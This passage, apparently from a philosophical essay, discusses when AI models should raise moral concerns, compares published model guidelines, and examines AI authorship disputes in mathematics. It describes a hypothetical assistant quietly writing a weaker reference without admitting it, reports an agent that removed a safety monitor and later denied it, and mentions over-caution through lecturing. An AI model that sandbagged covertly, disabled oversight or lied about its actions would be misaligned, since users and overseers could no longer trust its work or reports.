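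The angry email is an easier case than the letter, though, because the sender is likely to regret it. A manager who is glad to see Daniel go might think hard about the two doses and still leave them out of the letter. If the assistant spoke up only to save users from regret, it would have no reason to mention the residents to her. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

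Other parts of the Spec deal more directly with people outside the conversation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. In this case the norms conflict, since people who write references are expected to be generous and people who run care homes are expected to take medicine records seriously. Care therefore gives the assistant a reason to think about the residents, but it doesn't determine which norm should prevail.

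The journalist Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can still change most of the rules, with firm limits only where people need protection. A company that sells software for writing references could presumably instruct the model to leave out its remarks, as long as the letters stayed within those limits. OpenAI also concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the Spec is a better guide to the company's aims than to what the manager would receive.

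Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), counts lecturing people who haven't asked for moral advice among the faults of an over-cautious assistant, along with adding needless caveats and assuming bad intentions on thin evidence. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards the user's autonomy. The letter falls outside that rule because the danger is to other people.

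But Anthropic also wants Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional. These include pointing out when a course of action seems mistaken while leaving the decision to the client, and not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf. In a summary of the constitution, Anthropic ranks being ethical above being helpful when the two conflict. This ranking matters if the manager wants a false statement about Daniel's records. It gives less guidance if she only leaves something out, because people disagree about whether an omission in a reference deceives anyone.

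Both companies object to unrequested lectures but leave room for a relevant remark. Such a remark points out something about the letter that the manager may have missed, without telling her what kind of person to be. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, and a manager in a hurry may take even a remark as a lecture. Adding one sentence about the doses below the finished letter seems to fit both documents best.

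### An illustrative threshold

A small calculation with invented numbers can show how the severity of a possible harm should affect the decision to speak. Neither company appears to use this calculation, based on its published guidance.

Let p be the chance that a prompt is warranted, for instance because the manager has overlooked a risk she ought to consider. A warranted prompt brings a benefit B, an unwarranted one costs C, and silence counts as zero. The expected value of prompting is pB − (1 − p)C. This is greater than zero, and the assistant should prompt, when

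p > C / (B + C).

Only the ratio between B and C matters, so we can set C to 1. For unrecorded medicine, the benefit B might be 20, which makes the threshold 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If Daniel's only fault were arriving late on Mondays, B might be 2, and the threshold would be 1/3, or about 33 per cent.

Now suppose the assistant puts the chance at 10 per cent in both cases. Prompting about the medicine is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so the assistant should raise it. Prompting about the lateness is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7, so it should just write the letter. The assistant should therefore sometimes raise a serious matter even when it is probably mistaken. It has good reason to phrase the prompt tentatively, since nine managers out of ten would have an answer ready.

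The formula compares prompting with silence, so it doesn't distinguish between kinds of prompt. A question that delays the letter is a greater burden than a sentence added below it. If the question has a burden of 4 and still brings a benefit of 20, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. Even above that level, adding a sentence would be the better choice unless the question achieved something more, such as finding out about Daniel's retraining.

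It also adds up benefits and burdens regardless of who receives them. In this example, the residents get most of the benefit, while the manager bears the burden of an unwarranted interruption. Of these people, the developer hears only from the manager, through ratings and cancelled subscriptions. If the developer gave the residents' benefit only a tenth of its proper weight, B would fall from 20 to 2 and the threshold would rise from 5 to 33 per cent. The assistant would then stay silent about the medicine at a 10 per cent chance, and its users might well be more satisfied. Daniel's possible loss should also count, which would reduce B.

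The calculation also leaves out the effect of repeated interruptions. The first remark about a reference may barely bother the manager, but the fifteenth may make her stop using the assistant or stop reading what it writes below the letters. If the harm from a remark rises from 1 to 5 while the benefit stays at 20, the threshold becomes 20 per cent. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could avoid repeating a point she has already answered.

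The hardest part is deciding what counts as warranted, since p has no clear meaning until that is settled. The manager may call the prompt unwarranted because she had already made up her mind, while a resident's daughter may think it was plainly warranted because the manager had already decided. Asking users afterwards whether they were glad of a prompt wouldn't settle the matter, since the prompt may have changed their standards and the daughter wouldn't be asked. In practice, the developer decides what is warranted by choosing which replies to reward in training, and a precise-looking threshold can make that moral choice look technical.

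### Neither helping properly nor objecting

The assistant could also write a lukewarm letter, saying that Daniel "attended regularly and got on with colleagues", without telling the manager that it had held back. This would combine the faults of silence and refusal. Experienced readers of references would take the letter as a warning. Daniel might lose the job without anyone at either home having decided that he should, while the manager believed she had recommended him.

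The lukewarm letter is hypothetical, but an AI system can give a false account of its own work. Constantin describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which one of the company's agents took out a safety monitor and later denied it. That agent hid something it had done, whereas the assistant in the letter example would hide how little it had tried.

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to hold back secretly. Anthropic allows Claude to decline without always giving its reasons, but not to deliberately do weaker work while pretending otherwise. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI already told its models to be explicit when they could not follow an instruction. In the 2026 version, it asks them to be truthful about what they do and, by Mowshowitz's account, to flag disagreements with decisions.

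Heidegger's account of tools helps explain why concealment makes the failure worse. A carpenter discovers that a hammer head is loose by trying to use the hammer, but a lukewarm letter looks finished, so the manager carries on with her routine and nothing prompts her to reconsider. Even a tactless lecture would have let her argue back, correct a misunderstanding about the doses or write the letter herself.

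Companies that discourage moralising could conceivably make this failure more likely, though this is speculation. If training penalises comments and refusals but overlooks slightly worse work, a model may learn to do slightly worse work instead of objecting openly. A developer that counts only lectures and refusals would miss the lukewarm letter. To detect it, the developer would have to request references from notes that differ only in whether they mention the two unrecorded doses, and compare the quality of the letters.

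## Whether AI multiplies moral breakdowns

An assistant that mentions the two missed entries might trigger a moral breakdown in the care home manager, while one that quietly writes a lukewarm letter might prevent it. AI could therefore make breakdowns more or less frequent. The claim that it multiplies them can mean that a new technology unsettles a practice a whole profession took for granted, or that assistants interrupt individual users with moral questions. AI can also prevent breakdowns by supplying an answer so quickly that nobody stops to think. These effects could all occur at once, so evidence that one occurs doesn't show whether the others do.

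In the preface to his 2024 book, Zigon makes a sweeping version of the claim. He uses "breakdown" for whole periods of transformation, including the present one, and lists technology's growing influence on everyday life among the changes. He thinks earlier upheavals produced the main schools of moral philosophy: virtue ethics when empires absorbed the city-states, duty-based ethics with Newtonian physics and Cartesian rationality, and consequentialism with industrial capitalism and colonialism. If he is right, upheaval is nothing new, and only a comparison with those periods could show that AI has brought more of it. We also can't infer from a period of upheaval how often any one person stops to think, since many people live through one by picking up new habits as they go.

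### How technology unsettles a routine

*Techno-moral change* happens when a technology changes moral norms, concepts or practices. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra helped to establish the idea. In 2007, he and Arie Rip wrote that people normally don't notice their moral routines, and that new technologies can expose these routines to argument. They called the routines "morality" and the argument "ethics", which is very close to the distinction Zigon drew in the same year, although they had public controversies in mind and Zigon was thinking of someone on a train.

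John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra set out six mechanisms of techno-moral change in 2023. A technology can add options, make a choice easier or harder, enable new relationships, alter the burdens and expectations within existing ones, shift the balance of power, or change how people perceive a situation. Several of these apply to AI in mathematics. AI lets people publish proofs that no person devised. It makes papers easy to write, though refereeing them is still hard work. It also gives companies with unreleased models an advantage over mathematicians who can't use them.

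Philip Nickel argued in 2020 that innovation can undermine a norm without clearly replacing it, which leaves people uncertain about what they owe each other. One of his cases is the mechanical ventilator, which let doctors keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working. They then had to ask whether such a patient was dead, and whether they could remove organs for transplant. Uncertainty about a norm is a likely cause of breakdowns, but people who rarely need the norm can carry on as before for years.

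The values behind a norm may stay the same when the norm changes. In *Moral Change in Philosophy and Anthropology*, Eriksen and Hämäläinen give the example of coughing in public, which most Europeans and Americans thought gross but fairly harmless until COVID-19 made it reckless. People still believed they shouldn't harm those around them, but they now applied that belief to coughing.

### Who signs a mathematical paper

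Until recently, a mathematician who had proved a theorem could put her name on the paper without any moral reflection. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies, states the norm behind this habit, which is that authors should understand the argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Usually the same people had also come up with the ideas, so nobody needed to ask which of these things made them the authors. Now someone can prompt an AI system to produce a proof that she neither devised nor understands. Such cases make it clear that a signature used to imply several things at once, namely that the signer had devised the argument, understood it, checked it and took responsibility for it.

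People tried several ways of signing such work in 2026. In February, four physicists added an OpenAI manager to their author list "on behalf of" ChatGPT, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?* In May, OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, listed only the company as author. When a blogger named the staff who had prompted the model and checked the proof, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck replied that the achievement belonged to the whole company, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026).

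The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses and thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for human beings (covered in Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, 2 June). Quanta Magazine reported in November that Anthropic nevertheless names its model Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs as a company (*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*).

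OpenAI defended its practice in August in a statement reproduced in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. The company says that its staff prepared the manuscripts and take responsibility for the proofs, but that its system generated the arguments, so claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the results came about. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes leading computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility, and it doesn't accept collective authorship. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the system that made the main contribution can't be listed as an author under these rules, and the staff who take responsibility may not have contributed enough to qualify.

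Much of the argument is about which of these requirements matters most. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. One reader of Silicon Reckoner replies that the human authors are responsible for the whole paper anyway, so they could list an AI system as a co-author without giving it any responsibility. Both sides value honesty about who did what, but, as with coughing, they disagree about what that value now requires.

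The practice is in dispute, but this doesn't mean that every mathematician who signs a paper has a breakdown. The graduate student Seyoon Ragavan sent a new cryptography proof to his friend Yao-Ting Lin, who was in a meeting where he heard about another proof of the same result. "We are definitely living in strange times," Lin replied. According to Scientific American, both papers credited the same OpenAI model with the core ideas. Lin was evidently surprised, but the researchers had a workable solution, which was to sign the papers themselves and credit the model in the text.

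That solution is spreading fast. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August, when 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, according to the Quanta article, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to require detailed statements. He opens with his own, which mentions using a model to find words he could define but not recall. Someone writing her tenth such statement may think no more about it than about thanking her funders. For many mathematicians, any breakdown over signing may already be ending as Zigon would expect, with slightly different habits.

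Others do seem to be questioning what they are doing. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* quotes one mathematician describing a "profound spiritual crisis". Scientific American reports that Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, told colleagues to step back and ask why they do mathematics. Zigon associates this kind of question with a breakdown, although here it concerns a whole career more than a particular signature.

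AI raised the stakes and speed of some of the year's quarrels, but people have long fought over who came first and whom to leave out. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on related questions. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because of his employer. Buckmaster's and Bubeck's accounts of their conversations differ. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI denies any ties to other research.

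The question also comes up outside mathematics. In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) describes how Denmark's culture minister told an entrepreneur who had used AI on his autobiography that he hadn't written it himself. Bjerre thinks the author is whoever can answer for a text. This definition works well for an autobiography, since the entrepreneur can say whether the stories about him are true, but it helps less when people put their names to a proof they don't understand.

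### Inconsistent stances toward chatbots

AI can also unsettle how people relate to it. For *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) held three two-hour workshops with 22 qualitative researchers, who interpret material such as interviews. The team compared what participants said about AI with how they behaved while using it for research tasks.

People approached the system as a tool but often dealt with it in ways that resembled human company. One participant wrote in a survey that they would hate the idea of AI systems "making judgments about things", yet the workshop prompts include a request for the system to suggest a research question. Another said that AI adapts to what you want it to be but is "not really any one thing". Gulay and colleagues call this mismatch *relational dissonance* and attribute it more to the ambiguity of the systems than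 to any confusion among users.

This practice is unstable but shows little sign of a breakdown, because people mostly don't notice the mismatch while it is happening. A researcher who objects to machine judgment and then asks an AI for its judgment hasn't stopped to consider doing otherwise. At most she has an occasion for a breakdown, like the train passenger with the newspaper. The workshops also didn't compare AI with human helpers. Managers who call a human assistant "just support staff" may rely on that person's judgment all day, so some of the inconsistency may not be specific to AI.

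### Sixty-five prompts

Assistants that raise moral questions could cause breakdowns more directly. The number of breakdowns depends heavily on how rarely conversations warrant such questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 conversations warrant a reflection prompt, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980. The assistant would then give 16 warranted prompts and 49 unwarranted ones.

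| | Assistant prompts | Assistant says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warranted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Prompt not warranted | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the detector's 65 prompts, or about 25 per cent, are warranted, because ordinary conversations so outnumber the others that even a small error rate among them produces most of the prompts. Catching all 20 warranted cases would raise the share only to 29 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce the total to about 26 prompts, of which about 62 per cent would be warranted. By the threshold for prompting in the reference letter example, a 25 per cent chance that a prompt is warranted justifies a remark about unrecorded medicine but not one about lateness.

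Someone who has three conversations a day would see a prompt a little more than once a week. A prompt may not cause a breakdown, because the user may skip it, answer with a stock phrase, or have already thought about the matter. The same is true when the prompt comes from a person. In September, De Bie (2026, *On AI statements in mathematics papers*) spent a week opening every new paper in two branches of mathematics, and set out to contact some authors politely about their responsibility to report their methods. An author who gets such a message may reconsider how she works, or may just add a sentence to the paper.

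To continue the example, suppose that half of the 16 warranted prompts and one in seven of the 49 unwarranted ones make the user stop and consider acting differently. That gives 8 + 7 = 15 breakdowns. If three of the eight users who stopped after a warranted prompt would have done so anyway, the assistant has added 12 breakdowns per 1,000 conversations. Seven of those 12 lead people to doubt conduct that needed no second thought. A company that reported all 65 prompts as moral reflection would greatly overstate what it had achieved.

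### Answers that arrive before the question

An assistant can also end a breakdown early or prevent one. If a woman asks a chatbot whether she was unfair to her sister, she has already stopped to think, so a quick verdict can shorten her breakdown but can't prevent it. Prevention is more likely if she asks only for a message to her sister and the chatbot writes one that blames traffic for her being late, because writing it herself might have made her hesitate.

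Anthropic's study of how AI can undermine users' own judgment found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common in personal matters such as relationships. In some, the assistant wrote an entire message on a personal question and the user appeared to send it word for word. This suggests that people sometimes let the assistant make a moral decision as well as do the writing. But we can't tell from the logs what they would have done without it. Some might have thought hard, and others might have asked a friend what to write or sent something worse in anger.

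The experiments on sycophancy and Socratic questioning give mixed evidence on whether AI multiplies moral breakdowns. The researchers also assigned the chatbots, so the results don't show how often people choose to take a dilemma to one.

Bjerre cites a 2026 trial in which 70 clinicians used AI as a second opinion. Their diagnostic accuracy rose from 75 to 82 per cent, and they kept responsibility for the decision. So people can consult a machine and still be answerable for what they do. The trial dealt with diagnosis, though, where a later test can often show who was right. It isn't evidence that the doctors thought more, or that they would have if the question had been a moral one.

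If a chatbot replaces a priest, a parent or an advice column, the amount of moral reflection may stay the same. It would fall only if the chatbot replaced the person's own thinking, or a friend who would have asked an awkward question. Researchers will struggle to separate these cases using surveys. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, points to research suggesting that people may be unable to tell an AI's ideas from their own. A user could sincerely report that she had worked out a dilemma herself when she had mostly adopted the chatbot's suggestion.

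### What would show a rise

To show that breakdowns have become more frequent, a researcher needs to know how frequent they were before, because assuming there were none would exaggerate the change. Before AI, mathematicians sometimes had to decide whether a student's remark or a colleague's correction merited authorship. The argument about machine authorship also predates 2026. *AI Authorship* (Levy, 2024) argued in January of that year that an author need not be able to take responsibility.

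Researchers could repeat Wilhelm Hofmann's 2014 phone survey with the same questions, using the original results as a baseline for everyday life. But the survey counted moral events, not reflection, and AI would be only one of many changes since then that could explain any difference.

The statements in mathematics papers can't settle the question either. They could become more common because more people use AI, because more are willing to admit it, or because journals require them. If journals adopted Kretschmer's proposal next month, the statements would become much more common even if no mathematician hesitated more than before.

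A better measure would start from the disturbance rather than from reported reflection. A researcher could take papers whose central argument none of the human authors devised, and look for signs that someone had hesitated over one, such as a changed author list between drafts, a question to the editor or an unexplained delay. This method would miss people who worried but changed nothing, and some delays would have other causes. But it would avoid counting every disclosure as a moral crisis, and the researcher could apply the same test to papers from before and after AI, using older disputes over contribution for comparison.

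She would also need a comparison group, such as mathematicians in branches where AI proves little, although they read the same news and may worry about the same things. To test what an assistant's moral prompts add, a developer could randomly give some users a version that raises moral questions and others a version that doesn't. To test whether ready answers prevent breakdowns, the developer would also need a group that went without an assistant for some weeks. In each group, researchers could look for signs of breakdown, such as letters people rewrote, money they returned or decisions they postponed. Fewer signs wouldn't necessarily mean moral decline, because an assistant might have helped people act well at the first attempt, so researchers would also need to check what people decided.

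### Whether more breakdowns would be bad

Nickel considers whether moral uncertainty is always harmful. One view is that it is, because people who don't know their obligations can't be sure of meeting them. The other allows exceptions, for instance when the innovation turns out for the best or the uncertainty comes from deliberating well. The second view seems more plausible for breakdowns, since a routine that nobody questions may be unjust. In the town where care homes write glowing references for staff they want to get rid of, more breakdowns among managers would probably be good for the residents.

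A dispute at the California Institute of Technology shows how an interruption can improve a plan. In August 2026, students announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems. Anthropic had agreed to provide a million dollars in computing credits, and OpenAI pledged the same amount. A graduate student drafted an open letter warning of destructive effects on mathematics. About 2,000 mathematicians signed it, and roughly as many people applied to take part or judge. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Tao and a Caltech professor, Sergei Gukov, then got the two sides to talk.

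The organisers came to think they could advance mathematics without solving an open problem. A student who had signed the letter suggested finding new proofs of old results, and the organisers took up the idea. One of these results has an existing proof of more than 250 pages. Some teams would then spend two months revising their work with mentors. Both AI companies had dropped out by the time the two sides announced the new format in September. The organisers had questioned their own aim and changed it, which is more than a return to routine. But they had two senior mathematicians to bring the two sides together, and most people whose routines fail have no such help.

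A breakdown can also help people distinguish a purpose they care about from a habit that is only familiar. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits that he, like many of his colleagues, fears for his job. He argues that mathematicians should protect the human ability to understand mathematics, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working. Few mathematicians had reason to draw that distinction when solving a problem and understanding it usually went together.

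The new rules people propose may also be unfair. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would subtract from a paper's human contribution whatever standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Someone who spent two years on a lemma could then lose credit for it because a model released just before her evaluation can prove it in an afternoon.

Repeated questioning is also tiring, as it is for the Urapmin, whose breakdown has lasted for decades. It is harder on some people than on others. A tenured professor can spend a year asking what mathematics is for, but a graduate student applying for jobs this winter has to decide now how much AI to use and what to admit to. The committees that read her papers may not agree on what counts as her own work.
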